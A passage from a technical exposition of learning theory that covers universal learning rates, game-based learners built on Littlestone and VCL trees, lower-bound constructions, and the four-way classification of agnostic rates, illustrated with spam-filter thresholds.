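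The next step depends on perfect labels. A classifier with zero error never makes a mistake on the held-out half. So if at least nine tenths of the classifiers for b* have zero error, b* passes the test, and the learner chooses b* or a smaller size. With noisy labels, even the best classifier would make mistakes on the held-out half, so the test would reject good classifiers.

A batch size that is too small could still pass the test by luck. Suppose that for some b below b* the game learner has positive error with probability above 0.3. Then there is an ε > 0 such that the error exceeds ε with probability above 0.25. Except with exponentially small probability, more than a fifth of the classifiers for b then have error above ε. Each of these makes no mistake on the held-out half with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so b almost certainly fails the test. The number of sizes below b* does not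 grow with n, so the total probability of choosing a bad one is exponentially small.

The learner therefore chooses a batch size at which each classifier has zero error with probability at least 0.7. By Chernoff's inequality again, except with exponentially small probability, more than half of these classifiers have zero error, and so does the majority vote of all the classifiers. The expected error of the vote is at most the probability that its error is positive, which is at most Ce^(−cn). The constants C and c depend on P through b* and the levels ε.

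This argument works for any learner whose probability of positive error tends to zero on every realizable distribution, including the deliberately bad one. Bousquet and colleagues conclude that a class of at least three concepts has an exponential rate exactly when such a learner exists.

### Ruling out one pattern of labels

No such learner exists for thresholds on the real line, since it would have to find the exact cut-off from a finite sample, whatever the cut-off is. For classes like this, with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, Bousquet and colleagues use a game with a more modest goal. In round k, the opponent names k points and the learner answers with a pattern of k labels. As before, the learner wins once no concept agrees with all the answers. An infinite VCL tree is a winning strategy for the opponent, so when the class has no such tree, the learner has a winning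 strategy.

The learner treats the strategy's answers as forbidden patterns. It starts with k = 1 and reads the examples in order. At each step, it compares the labels of the latest k examples with the strategy's answer for those points. If they match, the game moves to the next round and k increases by one. Otherwise, nothing changes. Matches can happen only finitely often, because the strategy would otherwise reach a point where no concept fits the data. So k eventually stops growing, and the forbidden pattern never appears again.

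For thresholds on the real line, the strategy can begin by answering 1, which forbids the spam label. When the first spam message arrives, k increases to 2. For any two different scores, the strategy now answers 1 for the lower and 0 for the higher. No threshold produces these labels, so k never increases again.

In the class that combines real thresholds with the finite cubes, the final value of k depends on the data. If the first point with label 1 is a real number, only thresholds remain and k stops at 2. If it lies in the block of 50 points, only concepts supported on that block remain. If the opponent then repeats a point or names one outside the block, the strategy can win at once by answering with a label that contradicts the earlier ones. Otherwise, the first nine rounds use at least 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 of the 50 points, and the tenth needs ten new ones, so k stops at 10 or earlier.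 The data thus reduce the problem to a finite one, even though the whole class has infinite VC dimension.

### Predicting from partial concepts

A forbidden pattern limits the possible labellings but does not yet give a prediction. A partial concept is a function that may be undefined at some points, and a partial concept class is a set of such functions. The class used here contains every function that assigns 0 or 1 to finitely many points, is undefined elsewhere, and never produces the forbidden pattern on any k of those points. A partial concept class shatters a set of points if its members produce every labelling of that set with 0s and 1s, so undefined values do not count.

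The partial concept class here has VC dimension at most k − 1, because no concept in it produces the forbidden labelling on any set of k points. If the forbidden pattern has probability zero on k fresh examples, then with probability one it appears on no group of k examples in a finite sample, so some partial concept in the class matches the whole sample.

Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran began the systematic study of partial concept classes in 2021. They proved that finite VC dimension still characterizes PAC learnability for these classes, according to *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023). We cannot always fill in the undefined values and work with an ordinary concept class instead. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) reports that Alon and colleagues found an easily learnable partial class that no ordinary class of bounded VC dimension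 can represent.

The one-inclusion graph predictor, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994, avoids this problem because it needs only the possible labellings of the points at hand. Given n − 1 labelled points and one new point, the learner builds a graph whose vertices are the labellings of all n points that the class allows. An edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one point. At most two labellings match the known labels, and they can differ only at the new point. If only one matches, the learner predicts its label for the new point. If two match, an edge joins them, and the learner has to choose between them.

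To choose, the learner directs every edge and predicts the label at the end it points to. The directions must not depend on which of the n points is new. Since the points are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the new one. The learner makes a mistake exactly when the edge for the new point leads away from the true labelling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that, for a class of VC dimension d, the edges can be directed so that at most d leave each vertex, which gives an expected error of at most d/n. Here d is at most k − 1, so the expected error is below k/n.

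If three different scores are listed in increasing order, a threshold can label them 000, 001, 011 or 111. These labellings form a path with three edges. If every edge points towards 000, each vertex has at most one outgoing edge. The same is true for more scores, so with n training examples and one new point the expected error is at most 1/(n + 1). With these directions, the learner predicts 0 whenever both labels are possible, so its cut-off is the lowest score among the spam training examples.

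### From patterns to a linear rate

The learner does not know when the forbidden pattern has stopped appearing, so it uses batches here too. It plays the pattern game on batches from the first quarter of the sample. It then chooses the smallest batch size for which fewer than a quarter of the batches have a forbidden pattern that reappears in the second quarter of the sample. This test also relies on perfect labels, because label noise could produce a pattern that the true concept rules out. For each batch of the chosen size, the learner builds a one-inclusion predictor from the second half of the sample. It outputs the majority vote of these predictors.

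The vote helps less here than in the exponential case, where most classifiers had zero error, because even a predictor with a correct forbidden pattern has an error of order k/n. At least 9/16 of the predictors have a correct pattern, except with exponentially small probability. If the vote is wrong at a new point, at least half of all predictors are wrong there, so at least 1/16 of them are wrong despite having a correct pattern. The probability of this is at most 16 times the average error of the predictors with a correct pattern, by Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value by the average.

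The pattern's length is at most b* + 1, where b* is again a sufficient batch size for P. The expected error is therefore at most about 32(b* + 1)/n, plus an exponentially small term. This is a linear rate whose constant depends on P.

### Strategies with well-defined probabilities

Both learners apply a game strategy to random data, so the probability that the strategy makes a mistake must be well defined. The Gale–Stewart theorem does not guarantee this, as Bousquet and colleagues show with an example that assumes the continuum hypothesis. They reorder the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many predecessors. Each concept assigns 1 to some number and its predecessors, and 0 to the rest.

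Suppose the opponent draws x₁ and x₂ independently and uniformly, and the learner answers 0 and then 1. The learner wins in the second round unless x₂ comes before x₁ in the new order. For any fixed x₁, x₂ comes before x₁ with probability 0, but for any fixed x₂, x₂ comes before x₁ with probability 1. The event that x₂ comes before x₁ therefore has no consistent probability, even though each concept on its own causes no difficulty.

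The theory's conditions exclude such classes by requiring a well-behaved parameter that describes the concepts, as the cut-off does for thresholds. Under these conditions, Bousquet and colleagues prove that the ordinal Littlestone dimension is countable whenever H has no infinite Littlestone tree. They use this to construct winning strategies that are measurable, so the probabilities in the argument exist. The same method works for the pattern game. They knew of no simpler proof, even for countable classes.

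## What limits every learner, even with perfect labels?

The learners of the previous section reach the fastest rates that any learner can guarantee. To prove this, one must show that every learner learns no faster than this on some realizable distribution. Learning theorists call such results no-free-lunch theorems. In their proofs, fair coin tosses decide the labels, so a learner with no information about a point's label gets it wrong half the time. The last step is to find one outcome of the tosses on which the learner does about as badly as it does on average.

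### Random labels on a shattered set

The simplest case is the uniform lower bound from the first section. If H shatters a set of 2n equally likely points and each point's label is a fair coin flip, every learner's expected error after n examples, averaged over all labellings, is at least 1/4.

Larger shattered sets give stronger lower bounds on error. With K points, a fresh example falls on an unseen point with probability (1 − 1/K)^n, so the average error is at least half that probability. With 100 examples, the bound is 0.30 when K is 200 and 0.495 when K is 10,000. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so for any fixed n there is a realizable distribution on which the learner does hardly better than a coin toss.

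But none of these distributions stays hard as the sample grows. With K = 200, the bound falls to 0.00002 at 2,000 examples, and a learner that memorizes the labels it has seen nearly matches it. The argument therefore gives a lower bound only for uniform rates. A lower bound for universal rates needs a single distribution that stays hard at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Two candidates and the exponential floor

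Such a distribution is easy to find when there are only two candidates. The whole-number cut-offs 6 and 7 both label score 9 as spam but give score 6 different labels. Suppose half of all messages score 9 and half score 6, and a coin toss decides which cut-off is correct. With probability 2^(-n), all n training messages score 9, and the learner knows nothing about the label of score 6. In that case, the next message scores 6 with probability 1/2, and the learner then mislabels it with probability 1/2. The expected error, averaged over the two cut-offs, is therefore at least 2^(-n-2).

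For each n, at least one of the two cut-offs gives an error this large. There are only two cut-offs, so one of them must do this for infinitely many n. The single distribution with that cut-off rules out any universal rate faster than e^(-n).

The proof needs only two concepts that agree at one point and disagree at another. Hanneke, Moran and Zhang (2023), in *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning*, call a class with such a pair nondegenerate. With two labels, every class of at least three concepts is nondegenerate, which is why the classification of realizable rates assumes at least three concepts.

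### A random branch of a Littlestone tree

If H has an infinite Littlestone tree, coin tosses can choose an infinite branch of it. A coin toss labels the root, the edge with that label leads to the next node, and the process repeats there. Bousquet and colleagues give the node at depth k on this branch probability 2^(-k-1), where the root has depth 0. In the tree for real thresholds, the root 1/2 has probability 1/2, the next node (1/4 or 3/4) has probability 1/4, and so on. This distribution is realizable because, for every k, some concept matches the labels down to depth k, and the deeper nodes have a total probability of only 2^(-k-1).

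Now consider a fresh example at depth k. Its position in the tree reveals the labels of all the nodes above it, but not its own label. A training example at the same depth would show that label directly, and a deeper one would reveal it through its position. But with probability (1 − 2^(-k))^n, all the training examples lie above depth k. In that case the label is still a fair coin toss, whatever method the learner uses. The average probability of a mistake at depth k is therefore at least

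2^(-k-2) · (1 − 2^(-k))^n.

For n = 1,024, take k = 10. The probability that the learner has seen nothing at depth 10 or below is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, or about 0.37. In that case, the learner mislabels half of new examples at depth 10, which occur with probability 1/2,048. The average error is therefore at least about 1/(4en), or 0.00009. Including mistakes at other depths raises this bound to about 0.36/n, or 0.00035.

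With 2,048 examples, depth 11 replaces depth 10, and the probability of having seen no example there is again 0.37. The same distribution stays hard as the sample grows because every branch contains rare points at all scales. In the first section's rare-attachment example, by contrast, each value of p was hard only for sample sizes near 1/p.

### From the average to one bad branch

These bounds are averages over branches, but a universal lower bound requires one fixed branch. At each sample size, a different small group of branches could account for the whole average, while the error on every single branch eventually falls much faster.

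The error averaged over random targets can fall slowly even when the error for each target falls exponentially. *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1998) considers concepts that assign 1 to a single whole number and 0 to all others. The examples and the target number are drawn from the same distribution, in which the probability of the number i falls like 1/(i log² i). For every learner, the error averaged over targets is at least a constant times (n + 2)^(-5/2). Yet a learner that predicts 1 only at a number it has already seen with label 1 has an expected error of p(1 − p)^n when the target has probability p, which falls exponentially in n for every target. The average falls slowly only because rarer and rarer targets account for it as n grows.

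The random branch avoids this problem if we count only the mistakes at one depth for each n. Bousquet and colleagues use the depth 1 + log₂ n, rounded up. On every branch, a fresh example has probability at most 1/(4n) of being at that depth. The probability of a mistake there, averaged over the branches, is more than 1/(32n). If fewer than 1/16 of the branches had an error of at least 1/(64n), this average would be below (1/16) · 1/(4n) + 1/(64n) = 1/(32n). So at every sample size, at least 1/16 of the branches have an error of at least 1/(64n).

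Some branch must have such a large error at infinitely many sample sizes. If every branch had one at only finitely many, then for a large enough N, fewer than 1/16 of the branches would have a large error at any sample size beyond N. But at least 1/16 of them have one at every sample size.

Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of averages, gives the same conclusion with a better constant. The limit superior of a sequence is the highest level that it keeps approaching as n grows. For nonnegative quantities with a common upper bound, the lemma implies that the average of the limit superiors on the separate branches is at least the limit superior of the averages. Here the quantity is n times the probability of a mistake at the chosen depth. It never exceeds 1/4, and its average stays above 1/32, so on some branch the expected error is at least 1/(32n) for infinitely many n.

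The proof counts mistakes at only one depth to get a common upper bound. A poor learner could have a total error near 1/2 on some branches, and n times that error would have no upper bound. The bad branch depends on the learner but not on n. The result also covers randomized learners.

### When the VC dimension still matters

The bound 1/(32n) is the same for every class with an infinite Littlestone tree, while the uniform rate d/n grows with the VC dimension d. For some classes, the factor d is unavoidable even on a single distribution. Antos and Lugosi call a lower bound a strong minimax bound if, for every learner, there is a fixed distribution on which the learner's error is at least the bound at infinitely many sample sizes.

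The main example consists of k separate copies of the interval from 0 to 1, each with its own cut-off. A spam filter with a separate cut-off for each of k languages has this form, and the class of such filters has VC dimension k. Suppose the languages are equally common and the scores are uniformly distributed. Then for every learner and every ε > 0, some choice of the k cut-offs keeps the expected error above (1 − ε)k/(2n) at infinitely many n. The one-inclusion predictor guarantees an expected error of at most k/n, so no learner can improve on that guarantee by more than a factor of two for this class.

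In this proof only the cut-offs are random. A new message lies between two neighbouring training scores in its own language. If the cut-off also lies between them, the learner cannot tell whether the cut-off is above or below the new score. Each neighbour is about k/n away on average, and the nearer one is about k/(2n) away, which gives the bound. For any fixed cut-offs, the new message is next to a cut-off with probability at most 2k/(n + 1), which provides the common upper bound for Fatou's lemma.

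The same bound applies to any class that contains a copy of this structure. Antos and Lugosi list halfspaces in d dimensions with k = d, balls with k = d + 1 and axis-parallel boxes with k = 2d. For neural networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of m threshold units, k = md.

A large expected error could come from rare samples on which the learner fails badly. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) proved a lower bound on the probability of a large error, but with a distribution that could change with n. Antos and Lugosi extended this to a single distribution. For ten languages, their formula implies that the error is at least 1/n with probability close to 0.47, again for infinitely many n.

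Antos and Lugosi require some concept in the class to have exactly zero error, which is stricter than realizability. This difference can change a class's rate from exponential to arbitrarily slow. Let H contain every function that assigns 1 to finitely many real numbers and 0 to the rest. If one of these concepts is exactly correct, a learner that predicts 1 only at numbers it has seen with label 1 has an exponential rate. But H produces every labelling of every finite set, so it has an infinite VCL tree and requires arbitrarily slow rates in the classification of Bousquet and colleagues. The hard distributions have infinitely many points with label 1, so concepts in H can approximate the correct labelling but not match it exactly.

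### Slower than any given rate

Slow rates are easiest to see in the class of all functions on the whole numbers. Suppose the number k has probability p_k, with p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …, and one fair coin flip per number fixes its label. After n examples, the learner has seen at most n different numbers, so the unseen numbers have total probability at least pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …. The learner can only guess their labels, so its average error is at least half this sum.

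We can make this probability fall as slowly as we like. Suppose the numbers above n have total probability 1/log₂(n + 2). The average error is then at least 0.025 after a million examples. Increasing the data a millionfold, to a trillion examples, only halves this bound to 0.0125.

In 1968, Thomas Cover proved that for every learner and every δ > 0, there is a distribution for which the learner's error exceeds the Bayes error by at least n^(-δ) at infinitely many sample sizes n. *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) extends this result from n^(-δ) to any sequence that tends to zero. The distribution does not depend on n, and its Bayes error can be any number strictly between 0 and 1/2.

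A later theorem needs no label noise and gives a bound at every sample size. Let a_n be any sequence that decreases to zero from 1/16 or less. For every learner, some labelling of the whole numbers and some probabilities p_k give an expected error of at least a_n for all n. The proof chooses the probabilities to meet two conditions:

- The numbers above n have a total probability of at least 8a_n.
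- None of them has more than 1/(32n) of that total.

The second condition spreads the unseen probability over many numbers, so the learner's guesses are unlikely to be much more than half right. The probability that its error is below 2a_n is at most e^(−2n). These probabilities add up to less than 0.16 over all n, so with probability above 0.84 the error is at least 2a_n for every n simultaneously. This probability is an average over labellings, so some fixed labelling has a probability at least as high, and the learner's expected error on it is above a_n for every n.

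Letting the constant depend on the distribution does not make a rate achievable here. Suppose a learner's error were guaranteed to be at most C/log n, where C may depend on the distribution. Let a_n be proportional to 1/√(log n). For any C, a_n exceeds C/log n once n is large enough, so the guarantee fails on the distribution that the theorem provides for this a_n.

Knowing how the points are distributed does not help either. If the points are uniform between 0 and 1, we can cut the interval into pieces of lengths p₁, p₂, … and toss one coin for each piece. The proof then works as before, with pieces in place of whole numbers.

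### Consistency without a promised speed

No rate is possible for the class of all functions, but some learners are universally Bayes-consistent, meaning that their expected error tends to the Bayes error on every distribution. Charles Stone first proved in 1977 that such learners exist. One of them takes a majority vote among the k training points nearest to the new point. As n grows, k must also grow so that the vote averages out label noise, but k/n must tend to zero so that these points come from an ever smaller neighbourhood.

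Stone's result concerned points described by finitely many numbers. *Universal Bayes Consistency in Metric Spaces* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) determined exactly which metric spaces allow a universally Bayes-consistent learner. These are the "essentially separable" spaces, in which every probability distribution is concentrated on a separable part. A part is separable if it has a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point in it. A single modified nearest-neighbour rule is consistent in all these spaces. The paper also proved that no universally consistent learner exists for any other metric space, which was the first impossibility result of this kind.

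The spaces in the theory of universal rates are all separable, so a consistent learner always exists. Its error tends to its limit for each fixed distribution, but no single bound on the number of examples it needs to get within, say, 0.01 of that limit holds for every distribution. Consistency is therefore compatible with the slow-rate theorems.

### Why an infinite VCL tree is enough

The slow-rate proof for whole numbers uses one fixed sequence of points and needs a concept for every labelling of each finite part of it. An infinite VCL tree provides less, because the points at each node may depend on the labels above it. Bousquet and colleagues still obtain arbitrarily slow rates by again choosing a random branch, so that the coin tosses determine both the labels and the points.

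A branch of a Littlestone tree has only one point at each depth, so it cannot give such slow rates in the same way. If that point has probability much larger than 1/n, the learner has almost certainly seen it after n examples. A node of a VCL tree can contain many points, so its total probability can be much larger than 1/n while some of its points remain unseen, provided no single point has probability above about 1/n. To keep an error of order R(n), the node needs probability of order R(n) and therefore about n·R(n) points. The nodes must therefore grow without limit along each branch, although how fast they grow does not matter.

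The proof gives positive probability only to certain nodes on the branch and divides each node's probability equally among its points. It matches each of these nodes to a sample size at which the node will cause errors. For the rate R(n) = 1/log₂ n, with R(1) set to 1, the construction gives:

| Sample size n | R(n) | Points in the node | Probability of the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
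| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 1/8 | 32 | 0.077 |
| 2^512 | 1/512 | 2^503 | 0.0012 |

At n = 256, each of the 32 points in the third node has probability 0.0024, so the node has total probability 0.077. All the deeper nodes together have probability 0.0012. For a fresh example in the third node, the probability that no training example was at the same point or in a deeper node is about 0.40, and in that case the learner has to guess. The average error is therefore at least half of 0.077 times 0.40, or about 0.015, which is roughly an eighth of R(256).

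In general, the probabilities ensure that, at each matched sample size n, the learner has no information about the fresh point's label with probability at least about e^(-2), or 0.14. The node's probability is proportional to R(n) on every branch, so Fatou's lemma again gives a branch where the expected error is at least R(n)/40 for infinitely many n.

"Infinitely often" is much weaker here than "at every n". In the table, the sample size after 256 is 2^512, and between the two the error on this distribution can be far below the target rate. For example, after 10,000 examples, a learner that memorizes labels has almost certainly seen all 32 points of the third node, so its expected error is at most about 0.0012, which is below R(10,000)/40, or about 0.0019.

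The bound is still enough to rule out every universal rate. It also covers the class from the second section that has an infinite VCL tree but no infinite set whose finite subsets are all shattered. The random branch passes through only one node at each depth, so the argument only needs H to be able to label that node's points in every way after all the labels above it are fixed.

Hanneke and Moran note that the same result settles the slowest case of the agnostic classification. The hard distributions are realizable, so the agnostic setting includes them, although a universally Bayes-consistent learner still succeeds in the limit. The lower bounds for the faster agnostic rates add label noise to the constructions in this section.

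## Which rates are possible when no concept need fit?

Without the realizability assumption, a class can have four optimal rates instead of three. In January 2026, Hanneke and Moran proved that exactly one of the following holds for every class of at least two concepts:

- The class is finite, and its optimal rate is e^(-n).
- The class is infinite but has no infinite Littlestone tree, and its optimal rate is the near-exponential rate e^(-o(n)).
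- The class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, and its optimal rate is the super-root rate o(n^(-1/2)).
- The class has an infinite VCL tree and requires arbitrarily slow rates.

The table compares these rates with the realizable and the uniform ones for classes from the earlier sections.

| Class | Universal, realizable | Universal, agnostic | Uniform, realizable | Uniform, agnostic |
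|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept and its opposite | no error after one example | e^(-n) | no error after one example | n^(-1/2) |
| Any finite class of three or more concepts | e^(-n) | e^(-n) | 1/n | n^(-1/2) |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | e^(-n) | e^(-o(n)) | 1/n | n^(-1/2) |
| Finite cubes | e^(-n) | e^(-o(n)) | none | none |
| Hidden number | e^(-n) | e^(-o(n)) | none | none |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | o(n^(-1/2)) | 1/n | n^(-1/2) |
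| Finite cubes and real thresholds | 1/n | o(n^(-1/2)) | none | none |
| All functions on the whole numbers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | none | none |

In 2021, Bousquet and colleagues expected analogous results to hold beyond the realizable case. Their criterion did carry over for infinite classes, which the same two trees divide into the same three groups. The exponential and linear rates did not carry over, and finite classes need a group of their own. Whole-number thresholds can be learned as fast as a finite class in the realizable setting, but no infinite class can in the agnostic setting. Even the class of concepts that each mark a single whole number as spam, whose VC and Littlestone dimensions are both 1, has only a near-exponential agnostic rate.

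For real thresholds, the universal and uniform rates are equal in the realizable setting, but in the agnostic setting the universal rate is always at least slightly faster. The uniform lower bound of n^(-1/2) comes from near-ties that get closer as the sample grows. A single distribution must divide its probability among infinitely many such near-ties, so the share still undecided after n examples tends to zero.

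The universal and uniform rates in a row may come from different learners. For finite classes, Hanneke and Xu list both agnostic rates for ERM, so one learner achieves both. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) studies in general whether the two kinds of rate are compatible when each is achievable.

### Two rates that are not single functions

The rates e^(-n) and 1/n are single functions of n, while o(n^(-1/2)) and e^(-o(n)) each describe a family of functions. The definitions of the last two rates also differ in the order of their quantifiers.

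A class has the super-root rate if two statements are true:

- There is one learner for which √n · ex(n, P) tends to zero on every distribution P.
- For every rate R with √n · R(n) tending to zero, no learner reaches R on every distribution.

At a million examples, the rate R(n) = 1/(√n · ln n) is about 14 times smaller than 1/√n. The learner may be this fast on many distributions, but on others √n · ex(n, P) falls more slowly than 1/ln n. The same problem arises if ln n is replaced with ln ln n or any other function that grows without limit. The super-root rate is therefore like n^(-1/2) multiplied by a factor that tends to zero arbitrarily slowly.

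For the near-exponential rate, we have to choose the target before the learner. Let ψ be any function that grows more slowly than n, in the sense that ψ(n)/n tends to zero. The two statements are now:

- For every such ψ, there is a learner that reaches the rate e^(-ψ(n)) on every distribution.
- For every learner, there are such a ψ and a distribution P with ex(n, P) ≥ e^(-ψ(n)) at infinitely many n.

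For example, ψ can be n^0.9 or n^0.99. Doubling the sample size doubles the exponent in e^(-cn) but multiplies n^0.9 by 1.87 and n^0.99 by 1.99. The guarantee can therefore come as close to exponential as we like.

But no learner is best. For any learner, the second statement gives a ψ and a P, and we may assume that ψ(n) is at least 1. Like ψ, the function √(n·ψ(n)) grows more slowly than n, but it grows faster than ψ. A learner built for this new function has a smaller excess error on P at all but finitely many of the sample sizes where the first learner did badly. The second learner also has a distribution on which it does badly, and a third learner can improve on it there.

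In the super-root case, by contrast, a single learner satisfies the first statement, and its design does not depend on how fast √n · ex(n, P) falls.

### Ten concepts with and without noise

Finite classes have exponential rates in both settings, but the constants can be very different. Suppose H has ten concepts and the data are realizable. Let ε be the smallest positive error rate in H. A concept with positive error agrees with all n training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so ERM outputs such a concept with probability at most 10(1 − ε)^n. In the agnostic setting, let ε be the gap between the lowest error rate in H and the next lowest. The bound from the first section is 20e^(−ε²n/2). The table shows how many examples bring each bound below 0.1.

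| ε | Realizable bound | Agnostic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 105,967 |

When the gap ε between two concepts' error rates is ten times smaller, the realizable learner needs about ten times as many examples to tell them apart, and the agnostic learner needs about a hundred times as many. With perfect labels, one mistake rules out a concept, and a concept with error rate ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples. With noisy labels, even the best concept makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare mistake counts. After n examples, the best concept has made about εn fewer mistakes than the other, but chance can shift this difference by an amount on the order of √n. The difference is clear only once εn is well above √n, so n must be well above 1/ε².

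For example, suppose two concepts always disagree and have error rates 0.45 and 0.55. On 100 examples, the better concept makes ten fewer mistakes on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is also about ten, so the worse concept makes fewer mistakes in about 13 percent of samples. On 1,000 examples, the average difference is 100 and the standard deviation is only 31, so the worse concept makes fewer mistakes in less than one in a thousand samples.

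No other way of using the data avoids the squared gap. Hanneke and Moran quote a lemma from a textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett about a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ. A fair toss decides which, and someone has to guess after seeing n tosses of the coin. For γ below 1/5 and δ up to 1/(8e), or about 0.046, every guessing rule is wrong with probability above δ as long as

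n < (1/(8γ²)) · ln(1/(8δ)).

The two concepts above correspond to γ = 0.05. With δ = 0.01, the lemma implies that no learner can reduce its probability of choosing the wrong concept to 1 percent with 126 or fewer examples. For γ = 0.005, the same is true for up to 12,628 examples, about a hundred times as many.

This squared gap applies to labels that are close to coin tosses. If the best concept is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the counts vary much less by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it ignores this.

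### Why finite classes cannot be faster

The same kind of coin shows that e^(-n) is the best possible rate for a finite class. Suppose two concepts label a point x differently, and every example is at x and has label 1 with probability either 2/3 or 1/3. The better concept has error 1/3, and a learner that predicts the less likely label at x has error 2/3, so its excess error is 1/3.

Each label has probability at least 1/3 under both coins, so any sequence of n labels has probability at least 3^(-n) under both. Whatever the learner predicts after a given sequence is wrong for one of the two coins. If a fair toss chooses the coin, each of the 2^n sequences therefore adds at least 3^(-n)/2 to the probability of a wrong prediction, so that probability is at least (2/3)^n/2. The average excess error is at least a third of this, or (2/3)^n/6. As in the realizable proof with two cut-offs, one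 of the two distributions must then have an excess error this large at infinitely many n. Hanneke and Moran instead use the coin lemma with γ = 1/6 and get the lower bound e^(-n)/3 for n of at least 5.

This argument needs only one point and two concepts, so it also applies to a class consisting of a concept h and its opposite, 1 − h. One perfect label is enough to learn this class, but with the 2/3 coin, a majority vote over ten labels is still wrong about 14 percent of the time. The agnostic lower bound of e^(-n) is new only for classes of this kind. For every other class with more than one concept, it follows from the realizable theory, because every realizable distribution is also allowed in the agnostic setting.

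The slow rates for classes with an infinite VCL tree also apply in the agnostic setting, for the same reason. For the other infinite classes, the realizable lower bounds still hold but are too weak. For thresholds on the real line, for example, they rule out only rates faster than 1/n, which is much smaller than n^(-1/2). Closing the gap between these two rates requires lower bounds that use distributions with label noise.

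### When some other function beats the class

For the upper bounds, Hanneke and Moran divide the distributions into those that are Bayes-realizable and those that are not. A distribution is Bayes-realizable if the infimum of the error rates in H equals the error of the Bayes classifier. The first section's example with a correct cut-off of 0.5 and 10 percent of labels flipped is Bayes-realizable for thresholds. The example with spam between the scores 1/3 and 2/3 is not, since the best threshold has error 1/3 and the Bayes classifier has error 0.

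If a distribution is not Bayes-realizable, a universally Bayes-consistent learner is enough. The Bayes error is strictly below the infimum of the error rates in H, so the learner's excess error is negative, and therefore below every rate, once n is large enough. The constant C covers the finitely many smaller sample sizes. On a Bayes-realizable distribution, however, the same learner may approach the infimum from above arbitrarily slowly.

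So the final learner trains two classifiers. One comes from a universally Bayes-consistent learner, and the other from a specialized learner that has the desired rate on every Bayes-realizable distribution. Held-out data then decide between them. For the near-exponential rate, the learner sets aside a third of the sample and outputs the specialized classifier unless its held-out error exceeds that of the consistent one by more than

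√(6ψ(n)/n).

By Hoeffding's inequality, both held-out error rates are within half this margin of the true error rates, except with probability at most 4e^(-ψ(n)). When both are this close, the learner switches to the consistent classifier only if that classifier is at least as good as the specialized one. On a Bayes-realizable distribution, the output is then never worse than the specialized classifier, and the probability of an exception is within the desired rate.

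On the other distributions, the margin must be small enough for the learner to detect that the consistent classifier is better. Suppose ψ(n) = √n and, in the example with spam between 1/3 and 2/3, the specialized classifier has an error of 0.33 and the consistent one 0.02. With 3,000 examples the margin is 0.33, so the learner keeps the specialized classifier. With 30,000 examples the margin is 0.19, and the learner switches. If the specialized classifier's error is clearly below the infimum over H, the learner may never switch, but its excess error is then negative.

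This comparison would not work with ψ(n) = cn. The margin would stay at √(6c), which is 0.077 even for c = 0.001, and the learner might never detect a smaller advantage. For the super-root rate, the exception's probability only has to be of order 1/n, so a margin of √(8·ln(n)/n) is enough when the learner holds out a quarter of the sample.

### A target function for noisy data

On a Bayes-realizable distribution, the specialized learner still has to handle noisy labels, but it has a clear target, namely a function that has the lowest possible error and that concepts in H can approximate. The Bayes classifier is not always such a function. Suppose messages with scores between 0.1 and 0.2 are spam exactly half the time, while all others are spam if and only if they score at least 0.5. The Bayes classifier as defined in the first section resolves ties in favour of label 1, so it marks scores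 between 0.1 and 0.2 as spam, and no threshold comes close to it. The threshold at 0.5 has the same error, so it is a suitable target.

Hanneke and Moran show that such a function exists whenever H has no infinite VCL tree. The first step concerns how well a sample estimates how often each concept assigns label 1. A class has the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property if, for every distribution of the points, the largest estimation error over its concepts tends to zero on average as the sample grows, at a speed that may depend on the distribution. Richard Dudley, Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn proved in 1991 that a class has this property unless it shatters every finite subset of some infinite set. Such a set would give an infinite VCL tree, so every class without an infinite VCL tree has the property.

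The second step reduces H to finitely many concepts, up to a small error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had shown that the estimates converge exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of labellings that H produces on n random points grows more slowly than n. The number of possible patterns of disagreement between two concepts on these points is at most the square of the number of labellings, so its logarithm at most doubles. We can therefore also use a large enough sample to estimate the probability of disagreement for all pairs of concepts at once.

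For any ε, we can thus find m points on which the observed frequency of disagreement between every pair of concepts is within ε of the true probability. Two concepts that label these m points identically disagree on a fresh point with probability at most ε. There are at most 2^m labellings, so we keep one concept for each. Every concept in H then disagrees with one of these finitely many concepts with probability at most ε. A class is called totally bounded if this is possible for every ε. For thresholds and uniform scores between 0 and 1, the ten cut-offs 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 are enough for ε = 0.05.

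The third step constructs a limit function h\* from a sequence of concepts whose error rates tend to the infimum. For any ε, infinitely many of these concepts are within ε of the same member of the finite set, and so within 2ε of each other. Repeating this with smaller and smaller ε gives a subsequence whose members disagree less and less, and this subsequence converges to h\*. The error rates of two functions differ by at most the probability that they disagree, so the error rate of h\* equals the infimum.

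The function h\* need not belong to H. In the first section's example with whole-number scores and no spam, the error approaches zero only as the cut-off grows without limit, and h\* is the function that lets everything through. h\* also may not be unique. If every label is a fair coin toss, every threshold has the lowest possible error.

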